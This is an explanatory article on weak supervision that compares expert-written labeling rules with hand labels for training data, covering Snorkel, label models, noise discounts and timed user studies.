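# Expert-Written Rules versus Expert Labels for Supervising AI Training Data

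## What does it mean for an expert to write rules instead of labels?

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples that come with answers, called labels. A spam filter, for example, learns from emails that somebody has marked "spam" or "not spam". For many tasks, only an expert can give useful labels. An expert here is someone whose judgment on the task others trust and whose time is limited, such as a physician or a lawyer. The expert can label examples one at a time, or she can write rules, such as "an email that promises a lottery prize is spam", for a computer to apply to thousands of examples at once. Rules like these produce many imperfect labels that take little effort to produce, and training a model on such labels is called weak supervision.

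Researchers turned to rules because models need more labeled examples than experts have time to examine. Expert time is also expensive. Recruiters offer civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI systems (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026). Mercor, a startup that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day (The Star, *The work of helping AI destroy work*, 2026). *EvoPool* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of expert labels for one specialized dataset at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

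A rough calculation gives a result in the same range. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of sentences from online terms of service, which a model must sort by the kind of unfair contract term they contain, if any. The training set has 5,469 sentences. If a lawyer took a minute per sentence and charged $400 an hour, labeling them all would take about 91 hours and cost about $36,000.

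Money does not always solve the problem. *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* recruited fifteen clinicians over two years to judge intensive-care notes, each as a whole. Ten quit despite their interest in the work, because of the training required to access patient records and the difficulty of labeling 300 notes. The labeling took about 15 months, and the 300 notes, meant as a pilot, became the final dataset. Larger projects limit their use of experts from the start. *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) built a training set of 50,000 items for medical language models. Physicians corrected machine-written grading criteria in batches of 500, and examined every item only in a separate test set of 795.

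*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treats the same shortage as a safety problem, which it calls scalable oversight. People cannot look closely at everything an AI system does in training, so training relies on signals that are easier to collect but only roughly track what people care about. The remedies it lists include having users supply rules that each generate many weak labels.

### What a rule does

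*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) proposed that experts write rules for how examples could be labeled instead of labeling the examples themselves. A rule is a heuristic that gives a label to every example matching its condition. It can be an instruction that a language model applies, or a criterion in a rubric, which is a list of points for grading an answer. A rule can also be a short program, called a labeling function in the literature, and this kind is the simplest to follow.

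*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2019) presents a software system of the same name and illustrates it with the task of finding statements in biomedical research abstracts that a chemical causes a disease. Each pair of a chemical and a disease mentioned in the same sentence is one example, to be labeled "true" or "false". If the word "causes" appears between the two names, one of the rules labels the pair true when the chemical comes first and false when the disease does. Otherwise the rule abstains, meaning that it gives no label.

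The rule abstains when the word "causes" is missing, rather than voting "false", because a sentence can report a side effect in many other ways. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an analyst searching television news for interviews with Bernie Sanders. His name in the captions is a strong sign of an interview, but its absence is only a weak sign that there isn't one, because people rarely repeat his name after introducing him. Abstention lets an expert write rules for what she is sure of and leave the rest open.

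The expert does not need to know how to program. One rule in *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction* labels a clinical note as a case of cardiomegaly if the note contains a phrase such as "enlarged heart" or "ventricular hypertrophy", and assigns no label otherwise. The domain expert contributed a list of synonyms, which the researchers extended with GPT-4.

A rule's quality depends on its coverage, the share of examples on which it does not abstain, and its precision, the share of its labels that are correct. In the chemical–disease task, the Snorkel team wrote 33 rules that together gave an average of 1.8 labels per pair, so the average rule covered only about 5% of the pairs. Coverage can be measured by running the rule and counting its labels, but measuring precision requires a person to read the examples. For instance, the "causes" rule would wrongly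 label a pair true in the sentence "we found no evidence that aspirin causes asthma", and the rule's output would not reveal the mistake. A label from a person who examined that particular example is called a clean label, and people judge rules by comparing them with clean labels.

### From votes to a trained model

The usual procedure has three stages. First, a computer runs every rule on every unlabeled example and stores the results in a table with a row for each example and a column for each rule. Each cell holds a vote or an abstention. Some rows contain conflicting votes, and others contain no votes.

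Next, a label model combines the votes in each row into one label, often a probability. The obvious method is a majority vote, but this gives a reliable rule and a poor one equal weight. In papers on label models, a rule's accuracy usually means the chance that it is right when it votes. Suppose three rules vote on whether a chemical causes a disease, yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and the rules make errors independently.

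| Rule | Accuracy | Vote | Strength of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 |
| B | 0.6 | no | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 |
| C | 0.6 | no | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 |

Two of the three rules vote no, but the answer is probably yes because rule A's vote is stronger evidence. Rule A votes yes nine times as often when the true answer is yes as when it is no, while rules B and C each vote no only one and a half times as often when the true answer is no as when it is yes. Because the rules' errors are independent, the ratios on each side multiply, giving 9 for yes against 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for no. The odds are therefore 4 to 1 in favor of yes, or an 80% chance. It would take six rules like B and C, all voting no, to outweigh rule A.

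This is the simplest model in *Data Programming*. It assumes a rule is equally likely to abstain whatever the true answer, so abstentions don't change the odds. The result also depends on the starting odds. In the chemical–disease data, only about a quarter of the pairs are true. With starting odds of 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 1, the same three votes give odds of 4 to 3, and the chance of yes drops from 80% to 57%.

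Fu and colleagues estimate the rules' accuracies from the votes alone. How often two rules agree depends on the accuracies of both, and three rules form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. The method assumes that the rules do better than guessing on average and that, given the true answer, one rule's errors carry no information about another's. The second assumption fails for correlated rules, such as two searches for nearly the same phrase.

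The benefit of weighting varies by task. On the chemical–disease task, Ratner and colleagues found that it made the combined labels 4.9 percentage points more accurate than majority vote. On a task about chemical reactions, the gain was 0.1 points. Weighting can change the result only where rules disagree, which is often impossible when an example gets only one or two votes. Zhang and colleagues use plain majority vote by default and did not find consistent improvement from two more elaborate methods. The label model seems to matter less than the quality of the rules.

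The last stage uses the combined labels to train an end model, such as a neural network that reads the whole sentence. If an example has an 80% chance of being a yes, the training penalty for any prediction is 0.8 times the penalty if yes were correct, plus 0.2 times the penalty if no were correct. The network therefore learns less from doubtful labels than from confident ones.

An end model is needed mainly for the examples on which every rule abstains. Ratner and colleagues cite a sentence about myasthenia gravis, a muscle-weakening disease, showing itself "as weakness after magnesium administration". All 33 rules abstained on it, but the trained network correctly marked it as a report of harm from magnesium. During training, the network had seen other features of sentences that tend to occur alongside the phrases in the rules, and it can use those features when the phrases are missing.

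Across the whole dataset, the end model found 54% of the true pairs, while the label model alone found 30%. The end model was less precise, though. Of the pairs it marked as true, 39% were correct, compared with 52% for the label model. An end model can also work on data that the rules can't be applied to. In another Snorkel project, radiologists helped write rules for the text of X-ray reports, and the resulting labels were used to train a network that takes only the X-ray images as input.

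### The clean labels that remain

Rules reduce the number of examples an expert has to examine, but the usual pipeline still needs two small sets of clean labels. The expert reads the development set for ideas, tries out her rules on it, and uses it to choose the end model's settings. The test set stays hidden until the end, when it is used to measure how well the finished model performs. In the Snorkel projects, people who had not worked on the rules labeled the test sets, so that nobody could fit the rules to the test data.

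The labeled development and test sets can be tiny next to the training data. A Snorkel project that extracted mentions of pain from hospital records had 225,607 unlabeled training examples, 913 development examples and 604 test examples. Where no labeled sets existed, the Snorkel team's collaborators spent at most several hours making them. For the terms-of-service task, Zhang and colleagues had a law graduate student, who was also a coauthor, write the rules from a development set of 24 sentences. They then scored the rules on a separate set of 200 clean labels.

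Rules do not seem to remove the need for clean labels. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested several weak supervision methods on eight language datasets. Without clean examples for choosing the settings, the trained models did about as well as the raw labels from the rules, or worse. In most cases, about 30 clean examples per class were enough to choose the settings, and more added little. For a task with ten classes, the expert would still have to read about 300 examples before benefiting from the rules.

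A fair comparison therefore has to count all the expert time that rules require, including time spent on clean labels and checking, not just the writing time measured in a user study of Snorkel. The question is then whether rules or labels produce a better-supervised model for the same number of expert hours, and what errors go undetected with each.

The second half of the question needs to be asked separately because a test score can be good even when a rule is bad. Suppose a rule mislabels one kind of pain record, which makes up one in a thousand records. The rule would put about 225 wrong labels into the hospital project's training set, but a test set of 604 records would contain, on average, fewer than one record of that kind.

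## Why might one rule be worth many labels?

Suppose a specialist has 100,000 unlabeled documents. She takes one minute to label a document and 30 minutes to write a rule. In half an hour she can label 30 documents by hand, or write a rule that covers 5% of the collection and let a computer label 5,000.

These numbers are made up but plausible. The average rule in Snorkel's chemical–disease task covered about 5% of the examples, and participants in the Snorkel user study by Ratner and colleagues wrote a median of 10 rules in two and a half hours, or one every 15 minutes.

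The rule's advantage depends on the size of the collection. In a collection of 500 documents, the same rule would match only 25, fewer than the specialist could label by hand in the same time. As the collection grows, the rule can label more documents without more work from her, while each extra hand label takes her another minute.

The 5,000 labels are worth less than 5,000 clean ones, though, because some of them are wrong and because the documents resemble each other.

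### The discount for wrong labels

Learning theory gives an estimate of what an unreliable label is worth. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) imagined a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers by studying inspectors' verdicts on travelers whose bags they have searched. Each verdict has the same chance of being wrong, whether the inspectors miss a smuggler's stash or accuse an innocent traveler. The official compares a list of candidate classifiers and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest verdicts. The estimate concerns how many travelers the official needs to see before that choice is likely to be a good one.

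Let η be the chance that a label is wrong, and suppose a candidate classifier is wrong on a share d of the examples. The candidate disagrees with a label when the candidate is wrong and the label is right, or when the candidate is right and the label is wrong. The chance of a disagreement is therefore

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

If one label in five is wrong, a perfect classifier disagrees with 20% of the labels, and a classifier that is wrong on 10% of the documents disagrees with 26%. With correct labels, the figures would be 0% and 10%, so the wrong labels narrow the gap between the two classifiers from 10 points to 6.

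The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of the gap's size, just as a pollster must interview four times as many people to halve the margin of error. Labels that are right 80% of the time shrink the gap to 0.6 times its size, so detecting it takes 1/0.36, or about 2.8, times as many examples. Each of these labels is therefore worth about 0.36 clean labels. In general, a label with accuracy a is worth about (2a − 1)² clean ones.

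| Precision of the rule | Clean labels that one of its labels is worth | Clean labels that 5,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.81 | 4,050 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 3,200 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 1,800 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 800 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 200 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

At 80% precision, half an hour of rule writing yields the equivalent of about 1,800 clean labels, 60 times what the specialist could produce by hand in that time. At 50% precision, the rule's labels are no better than random guesses and provide no useful information for training.

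Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out the result in full. With N candidates, the official has a probability of at least 1 − δ of choosing one with an error rate below ε, provided the number of examples m satisfies

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

This many examples are enough, but fewer might do, so the formula could overstate the effect of noise. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proved a lower bound on the number of examples needed, with the same factor of (1 − 2η)². That bound holds even for learners with access to quantum data, so the discount is not just a product of one proof. Both results are loose about constant factors, so the 1,800 is a rough figure.

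The result also assumes that there are only two possible answers and that one of the candidates is a perfect classifier. Every label must have the same chance of being wrong, which must be below one half, and the errors must be independent. The examples must be a random sample of the cases the classifier will later face. Finally, the learner has to find the candidate that disagrees with the fewest labels, which Angluin and Laird showed can be computationally infeasible even for a simple family of classifiers.

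Rules fit these conditions poorly. Angluin and Laird thought their model appropriate where a reliable mechanism selects the examples and a separate, noisy one classifies them. A rule both selects the documents and labels them. Its errors are also usually not random, because a rule that mislabels one document tends to mislabel similar ones. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) calls random label noise "relatively benign" compared with the other kinds it covers. The (2a − 1)² discount is therefore probably too generous to rules, and 1,800 is better read as an optimistic estimate.

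### The discount for similar documents

Suppose the specialist uses the cardiomegaly rule with only one phrase, "enlarged heart". All 5,000 notes then contain that phrase and get the same label. A model trained on them alone could fit the data perfectly by predicting "yes" for every note, so the specialist needs at least one more rule that labels notes "no".

Even then, the model could fit most of the labels by checking for the phrase, which would reproduce the rule using more computation. It learns something new only if notes with the phrase share other features, such as certain symptoms or test results, that also appear in notes without it. The model may find most of these features in the first few hundred notes, and the rest may mainly repeat them.

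Thirty randomly chosen notes avoid this problem. On average, one or two would contain the phrase, and the other 28 or so would come from the 95% of the collection that the rule doesn't cover.

The size of this second discount depends on how varied the matching documents are, so no single formula covers it. It would have to reduce the 1,800 by a factor of 60 before the rule was worth no more than 30 hand labels. In a collection of 10,000 documents, the rule would label only 500, the discount for errors would leave 180, and a second discount of just a factor of six would reduce the rule's value to 30 hand labels.

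More rules cover more kinds of documents, but their coverage can overlap. Twenty rules that each cover 5% of a collection would cover all of it only if no two matched the same document. In a genomics task from Ratner and colleagues' *Data Programming*, 146 rules together covered only 54% of the examples, and about 27% of the examples received more than one label.

A rule contains information that is hard to recover from labels. If only one or two of the 30 hand-labeled notes mention an enlarged heart, a learner is unlikely to work out that this phrase, rather than one of the hundreds of other words in those notes, explains the label. The specialist already knows this and can state it directly in a rule. In the Snorkel paper, Ratner and colleagues describe rules based on text patterns as a way to get "higher information density input" from experts.

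### More documents instead of more labels

As a model improves, each further gain takes more hand labeling. For most supervised methods, the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the excess error, which is the gap in error between the trained model and the best model of its type. Halving that gap takes four times as many labels, so a specialist who has already spent 30 hours labeling would need to spend another 90.

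Ratner and colleagues proved in *Data Programming* that, under certain assumptions, a model trained with a fixed set of rules improves with more unlabeled documents at the same rate as a conventionally trained model improves with more labeled ones. Halving the gap between the model's error and the lowest achievable error still takes four times as many documents, but the specialist doesn't have to label them.

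The argument has two steps. The first is that more documents make the label model's estimates of each rule's accuracy and coverage more precise.

The second step concerns the end model, whose training penalty weights each answer by its probability. Suppose the label model gives a group of documents an 80% chance of being a "yes", and 80% of them really are. If the documents that are really "no" look no different from the rest, the average weighted penalty over the group equals the average penalty from the true labels. With enough documents, training therefore produces the same model as the true labels would.

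In the simplest version of the theorem, the number of unlabeled documents must be at least

(356/ε²) · log(m/3ε),

where m is now the number of rules and ε is the typical error in the estimates of their accuracy and coverage. The bound on the end model's excess error shrinks in proportion to ε. This version assumes at least 2,000 rules, to keep the formula short. With 2,000 rules and ε = 0.1, it gives about 313,000 documents, so it is more useful for showing how error falls than for planning a project.

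The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- Given the true answer, the rules vote independently of each other, and the two answers are equally common.
- Each rule covers 30% to 50% of the examples and is right 80% to 90% of the time when it votes.
- The votes capture everything that a document's features reveal about the answer. Among documents with identical votes, the features give no further clue.
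- The end model is linear, and training comes close to finding the best linear model.

Ratner and colleagues relax some of these assumptions in a second theorem, which drops the fixed ranges for coverage and accuracy and allows rules to depend on each other if the expert specifies which ones do. They call the ranges arbitrary but roughly consistent with their experience. The coverage range doesn't match their own data well, though. In their news task, all 40 rules together covered 29% of the examples, so no single rule can have reached the 30% minimum. In a task on drugs and genes, seven rules together covered 8%.

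The assumption about votes and features, which the second theorem also requires, is harder to accept. It implies that when every rule abstains, the document's words carry no information about the answer. Yet the network trained with Snorkel correctly classified the sentence about magnesium and myasthenia gravis, on which all 33 rules had abstained. If the assumption were true, the network could only have guessed. The theorem therefore explains why more documents help a model learn what the rules express, but not why the model should do well on documents on which every rule abstains.

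### Early evidence from Snorkel

The Snorkel team tested the prediction about unlabeled data on three datasets by adding documents without changing the rules, and the end model improved significantly on each. For the largest collection, the hospital records with mentions of pain, the team reports that going from 100 documents to 50,000 raised the model's F1 score by 8.1 points. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision with recall, which is the share of true cases that a model finds.

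The finished model for this task scored 81.4. If that is the model at the top of the curve, the rules had already produced a score of about 73 from the first 100 documents, and 500 times as much data added about 8 points. That gain is useful and required no extra expert time, but it is not dramatic. It supports the predicted direction but not the predicted rate, because the theorem is about a different measure of error.

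Ratner and colleagues also compared the end model with the label model alone. They report that the end model raised recall by a relative 43% on average across four tasks, but the gain varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Recall, label model → end model | Precision, label model → end model | F1, label model → end model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions | 21.6 → 39.2 | 78.6 → 87.0 | 33.8 → 54.1 |
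| Pain in hospital records | 72.9 → 82.6 | 77.1 → 80.2 | 74.9 → 81.4 |
| Chemicals causing diseases | 30.4 → 54.3 | 52.3 → 38.8 | 38.5 → 45.3 |
| Spouses in news articles | 62.1 → 61.6 | 53.5 → 48.4 | 57.4 → 54.2 |

Recall rose by about 80% on the two chemical tasks, where the label model had missed most of the true cases. It rose by 13% on the hospital records and fell slightly on the news articles, where the end model was worse on all three measures. The end model seems to help most when the rules miss many cases, though four tasks are too few to be sure. Snorkel's developers also ran these tests, mostly with rules they had written or helped write.

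### Reusing rules

Class definitions often change during a project. Ratner and colleagues repeatedly saw Snorkel's users revise their classes or decide they needed finer ones, and then have to relabel their data.

Suppose a hospital project counts chest tightness as pain, and the clinicians later decide to make it a separate category. A specialist who has written rules can edit the ones that mention the chest and rerun them on all 100,000 notes. If she has labeled notes by hand, she has to reread the ones she marked as pain, because a label doesn't record which words she based it on. With 3,000 labeled notes at a minute each, that could take up to 50 hours, or much less if only a small fraction were marked as pain. Under either method, she would also have to correct the development and test sets.

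Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of reuse in BoxWRENCH, a set of benchmark tasks introduced in *Stronger Than You Think*. Both tests used a dataset of voice-assistant requests for which other researchers had already written English rules. Zhang and colleagues measured the results by the crossover point, the number of clean labels at which training on those labels alone catches up with training that also uses the rules.

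One experiment used rules that sort requests into 18 broad types, unedited, for a version of the task with 60 narrower types. When the rules assigned a request to a broad type, the computer picked one of the narrower types within it at random. Each broad type contains just over three narrower ones on average, so many of these picks must have been wrong. Even so, the crossover point was above 500 clean labels. Presumably the model had learned to recognize the broad types and needed the clean labels mainly to tell the narrower ones apart.

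In the other experiment, they applied the English rules to requests in Chinese, Japanese and Norwegian. For Chinese and Japanese, they translated each request into English with DeepL, a machine translation service, and used the English rules to label the translation. They then attached the label to the original request and trained a model for that language on the results. The crossover point was above 1,000 clean labels in both languages. If each label took a minute, matching the reused rules by hand would take at least 17 hours per language, though labeling a short voice request probably takes less than a minute.

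Translation errors did little harm. The dataset contains the same requests in every language, so Zhang and colleagues could also run the rules on the English originals and copy the labels to the other languages. Labels from the machine translations worked about as well as these copied labels. Translating the test requests into English and giving them to an English model worked worse than training a model for each language.

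The Norwegian experiment simulated a language with little data by keeping only a fifth of the Norwegian requests, about 2,300, and labeling them through translation as before. It replaced the rest with Norwegian translations of English requests that the rules had already labeled. The crossover point was above 1,500 clean labels, which suggests that reused rules may be most valuable where both data and labels are scarce.

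The dataset probably makes reuse look easier than it is. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, real Norwegian or Japanese users may ask for different things than English speakers do, and rules written from English requests would then miss some of what they ask for. A specialist moving her rules to a new hospital or country would face the same problem, and would need some clean labels from the new setting to measure it.

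## What do timed comparisons of rule writing and labeling show?

Timed comparisons measure how much supervision an expert can provide in an hour by writing rules or by labeling. Some people spend a set number of hours writing rules, others spend the same number labeling, and researchers score both results against the same clean labels. The few experiments of this kind have produced conflicting findings about which method works better, largely because they involved different tasks and different uses of the rules.

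### Marking noun phrases

In *Man vs. Machine*, Brill and Ngai (1999) had eleven students write rules, as homework, to mark the simple noun phrases in newspaper text, such as "the old man" in "the old man ran". One rule put brackets around a determiner such as "the", any adjectives, and one or more nouns, if a verb came next. The students developed their rules on 25,000 words of text already bracketed correctly. A machine-learning program learned its own rules from the same text.

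The students spent about six hours on average. The best three reached F1 scores of 88.0 to 88.4, just below the program's 89.0, and the other eight scored between 80.6 and 86.4. Brill and Ngai put the labor cost at about $40. But the program scored 92.0 with eight times as much labeled text.

Rare phrases explain most of the gap between the program and the best students. For patterns that appeared at least six times in the training text, the top three students found 93.5% of the phrases and the program found 93.7%. For rarer patterns, the students found 54.8% and the program found 62.8%. A program can learn hundreds of rules that each fix a handful of phrases, but writing that many is tedious for a person. The students wrote 36 rules on average and reached 90% of their final performance halfway through the time they spent.

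Both the students and the program relied on labels that other people had already spent time producing, so this was not a comparison of rule writing with labeling. Ngai and Yarowsky (2000), in *Rule Writing or Annotation*, also timed the labeling. Seventeen advanced computer science students wrote rules for the same task, and seven graduate students labeled sentences. Both groups started with the same 100 correctly labeled sentences.

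The labelers used active learning, in which the computer chooses the examples that a person labels next. The computer trained three models, each on a different part of the labeled sentences, and ran them on the unlabeled ones. It then picked the 50 sentences on which the models disagreed most, since disagreement suggests that the existing labels aren't enough to determine how a sentence should be labeled. The person labeled those 50, the computer retrained the models, and the cycle ran ten times. In a test on text that already had labels, active learning needed about half as much data as labeling sentences in the order they came.

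A batch of 50 sentences took 17 minutes to label on average, so all ten batches took a little under three hours. The rule writers worked for between 1.5 and 9 hours. For any given amount of time spent, the models trained on labels had a higher average F1 score than the rules. The difference was statistically significant up to at least 2.5 hours. Beyond that, the rule writers' scores varied too much for a firm conclusion.

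Ngai and Yarowsky found that labeling did better than rule writing, even though their comparison favored rule writing. They counted only the best six of the 17 rule writers, all native English speakers, but included all seven labelers, two of whom were not native speakers. The labelers were also not experts. On a final set of 100 sentences, their F1 scores against the reference labels ranged from 83.9 to 92.9, and each trained model scored close to the person who had labeled its data. More careful labelers might therefore have increased labeling's advantage.

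Ngai and Yarowsky also proposed a way to compare the two methods in money:

cost = D + S·c + T(L + M)

D is the cost of building the software, S is the number of correctly labeled sentences at the start, and c is the cost of each sentence. T is the number of hours worked, L is the hourly wage, and M is the hourly cost of running the computer. (The published formula adds S and c, but only multiplying them makes sense.) Ngai and Yarowsky assumed a wage of $12 for both jobs and computer costs of 24 cents an hour for labeling and 12 cents for rule writing. Excluding the starting costs, which were the same for both, 2.5 hours of labeling would cost $30.60 and 2.5 hours of rule writing $30.30. At these rates, comparing costs amounts to comparing hours. The formula matters more if rule writers earn more than labelers, which Ngai and Yarowsky thought likely because writing rules also takes some programming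 skill.

They gave several reasons for the result. The rules ran in a fixed order, each acting on the output of the one before, so a writer who changed one rule had to consider its effect on the others, which became harder as the list grew. A labeler can treat each sentence separately and keep going for weeks. Two people's labels also combine into one larger dataset, while two rule lists are very hard to merge. Rule writers varied more in skill than labelers. Labels can also train a better algorithm when one comes along, but a rule list stays the same until somebody revises it.

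Some of these reasons apply only weakly to a system like Snorkel, where rules vote separately. A second expert's rules just add columns to the table of votes, and the combined labels can train whichever end model is best at the time. Ngai and Yarowsky used the rules as the final classifier and never trained a model on their output, so their experiment shows that a model trained on labels beat a list of rules, but not that labels are better training data than rules.

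The task also suited labeling because almost every sentence contains several noun phrases. Labeling one sentence took 20 seconds and showed the model where each of those phrases begins and ends.

### Searching for rare examples

Labeling is much less productive when the examples that matter are hard to find. *Extreme Extraction* (2015) tested such a case with the rule-writing tool InstaRead, looking for statements in New York Times articles that someone attended a school, founded an organization, killed someone or married someone. One person, who knew the tool but had not worked on these four relations, spent an hour writing rules for each. Four paid annotators also spent an hour on each relation, marking sentences that expressed it, and their labels were used to train a conventional classifier.

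The experiment estimated precision from a sample of 100 and recorded how many statements each method extracted. Multiplying the two gives a rough count of correct statements.

| Relation | Rules, one hour | Labels, one hour | Labels, four hours combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended a school | 52,300 | 3,000 | 6,200 |
| Founded an organization | 18,900 | 2,300 | 7,300 |
| Killed someone | 4,300 | 0 | 0 |
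| Married someone | 57,400 | 3,500 | 8,500 |

One hour of rule writing beat four hours of labeling on every relation, even though the rules were again the final classifier. The annotators mainly struggled to find examples to label. Two of them began by reading articles in order and found almost none, then switched to searching for fragments such as "marr*", which is already close to writing a rule. For killings, the annotators found an average of only 36 examples in the hour.

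But InstaRead gave the rule writer a lot of help. It looked for phrases that connected pairs of names already known to have the relation, turned these into candidate rules, and ranked them by how much they would extract. The writer often only had to confirm a suggestion. Rules created with this feature produced about 84% of the extracted statements. The annotators could use any tool they liked, but nobody gave them comparable help, such as active learning. The classifier also used random pairs of names as negative examples, which may have hurt its precision. The experiment had only one rule writer, who already knew the software, so it shows what a well-equipped person can do with rules but doesn't show how well an average expert would do.

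### The Snorkel user study

Unlike these experiments, the user study by Ratner and colleagues trained a model with the rules that participants wrote. They invited 15 researchers from fields such as bioinformatics and clinical informatics to a two-day workshop, and reported results for 14. All participants could program in Python. The first day lasted seven hours, which seem to have included instruction and 2.5 hours for writing rules. The task was to decide whether a sentence in a news article indicates that two people are married to each other.

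Ratner and colleagues compared the rules with labels from crowd workers, not workshop participants. The crowd workers had taken 10 seconds per label on average, so 2,500 labels represented about seven hours of work. The researchers drew 15 random sets of that size and trained a model on each.

| | Mean F1 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from 14 participants | 30.4 | 12.0 | 48.7 |
| Hand labels, 15 random sets | 20.9 | 11.7 | 29.5 |
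| Hand labels, 55 random sets | 22.5 | 11.7 | 34.1 |

Eight of the 14 participants built models that matched or beat the hand-labeled ones. In the abstract, Ratner and colleagues report that experts built models 2.8 times faster and improved performance by an average of 45.5% compared with seven hours of hand labeling. The 45.5% is the relative increase in the mean score from 20.9 to 30.4, a gain of 9.5 points. Compared with the mean of the 55 random sets, a steadier estimate, the improvement is 35%.

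The 2.8 appears to be seven hours of labeling divided by 2.5 hours of rule writing. This leaves out the time spent on instruction, although Ratner and colleagues chose the seven-hour baseline to represent a participant who skipped both instruction and rule writing and labeled all day. If the whole day is counted for both methods, rule writing wasn't faster, but it produced better models on average. Leaving out instruction would be fairer for someone's second or third project, but the natural baseline would then be 2.5 hours of labeling, or about 900 labels, which the study didn't test.

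The hand-labeled models may also have been unusually weak. *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (2018) used the same news dataset but a simpler end model, logistic regression. That model's F1 score was 22.8 with 1,000 hand labels and 41.8 with 3,000, so with 2,500 it would probably have scored in the high 30s, above the average Snorkel participant but below the best one. The simpler model might have raised the participants' scores too, since it reached 50.1 when trained on rules derived from 30 written explanations. The choice of end model could therefore affect the result as much as the choice between rules and labels.

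Participants' scores varied widely, as Ngai and Yarowsky also found. The lowest scorers tended to write rules that labeled few of the unmarried pairs, which make up about 92% of the test data. The highest scorers wrote one or two broad rules for unmarried pairs and several fairly accurate ones for married couples. Strong Python skills and some experience with machine learning also helped, but experience with text mining did not. Ratner and colleagues' own rules scored 54.2, well above the participants' average, so practice probably explains some of the difference.

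Finding spouses in the news requires no specialist knowledge, so crowd workers could label a sentence in 10 seconds. Experts tend to be far slower on specialist material. *Can Large Language Models Improve SE Active Learning via Warm-Starts?* (2025) collects reports from software engineering in which experts produce 10 to 20 high-quality labels an hour. At that rate, a seven-hour day would yield 70 to 140 labels instead of 2,500. Rule writing might also be slower on a specialist task, but the Snorkel study can't show by how much.

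### Labels, rules and prompts in 15 minutes

Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, had the same people try each method. They asked 37 people with no programming experience to build filters that would remove unwanted YouTube comments about gun control. Each participant first labeled 100 comments as a personal test set, then spent 15 minutes on each of three methods, in random order:

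- **Labels.** Active learning selected comments for the participant to mark "remove" or "keep", and the answers trained a small classifier.
- **Rules.** The participant listed words and phrases, combined them into conditions and added exceptions. A language model suggested similar phrases.
- **Prompts.** The participant described unwanted comments in ordinary language, and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, applied the description to each comment.

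The differences in the final filters, in percentage points, were as follows. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Comparison | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules minus labels | +9.7* | −2.7 | +3.6 |
| Prompts minus labels | +7.4 | +20.5* | +14.1* |
| Prompts minus rules | −2.3 | +23.2* | +10.5* |

Rules removed fewer comments by mistake than the label-trained filter, but the two performed about equally overall. Prompts did clearly better than both because they caught many more unwanted comments. One participant explained that blocking a thousand words with a rule means listing all of them, whereas a language model given ten can infer the rest.

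Prompting also worked fastest, but it stopped improving early. On average, participants reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes, and they changed their prompts less and less after that. The scores for rules and labels were lower but still rising when the 15 minutes ended, so a longer session might have narrowed the gap. Precision was hard to improve with any of the methods. Refining existing categories of unwanted comments took more thought, and participants preferred adding new ones.

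Some participants who got stuck on their prompts turned to the other methods. They pasted in comments that the filter had misjudged, which amounts to labeling, or they listed forbidden words, which amounts to writing a rule. Neither approach always worked. One participant copied an unwanted comment into the prompt, and the model still let it through.

Which method people found easiest depended on what they wanted to express. Labeling was easiest for people who could recognize an unwanted comment but couldn't define it. Prompts were easiest for clear, general preferences, such as removing hate speech. Rules were easiest for specific topics, such as a particular bombing that someone didn't want to read about. Participants found labeling less mentally demanding and less frustrating than the alternatives, but no method was a clear overall favorite.

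This experiment is closer to an expert's situation than the Snorkel study in one respect, because each participant was the only authority on the right answers and did every job. For half of the test comments, at most 75% of participants agreed on what to do. But a physician's judgment has to be correct by standards other than her own, and a filter built in 15 minutes is a small project. Labeling the 100 test comments beforehand may also have helped participants put their preferences into words, which would favor rules and prompts. As in the noun-phrase experiment, the rules were used as the final classifier, not to train a model.

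A later experiment suggests that a program could do part of the work on prompts. In *Promptimizer* (2025), 16 people labeled comments, and a program used 20 of those labels to create an initial filter with an average F1 score of 71.0. Participants then revised the filter's prompt in three rounds, choosing mistakes to fix or editing the text directly, and raised the score to 75.6. When a program revised the same initial prompt for three rounds, using only the existing labels and no further human work, the score reached 74.9. All 16 participants preferred revising the prompt themselves, and many believed that their versions worked better. The experiment didn't compare equal amounts of human time, but it found no measurable benefit from the extra time people spent.

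### Newer tools that mix the methods

More recent studies mostly test tools that combine rules with labels. The latest, *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also compares rule writing and labeling separately. The researchers assigned 36 people with computer science backgrounds to four groups of nine. One group labeled by hand, one wrote rules in Snorkel, and two used the researchers' tool, DALL, which combines rules with active learning and suggestions from a language model.

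The groups first classified 370 restaurant reviews as positive or negative about the food. Accuracy rose steadily for the people labeling by hand. For those writing rules in Snorkel, it rose sharply at first, then slowed and ended lower. DALL users ended up about as accurate as the hand labelers. These results fit the earlier arithmetic for small collections.

The next task had 10,000 short texts, and DALL users reached 85% accuracy much faster than users of the other tools. Participants in one DALL group kept their rules from the restaurant task and reached high accuracy especially quickly.

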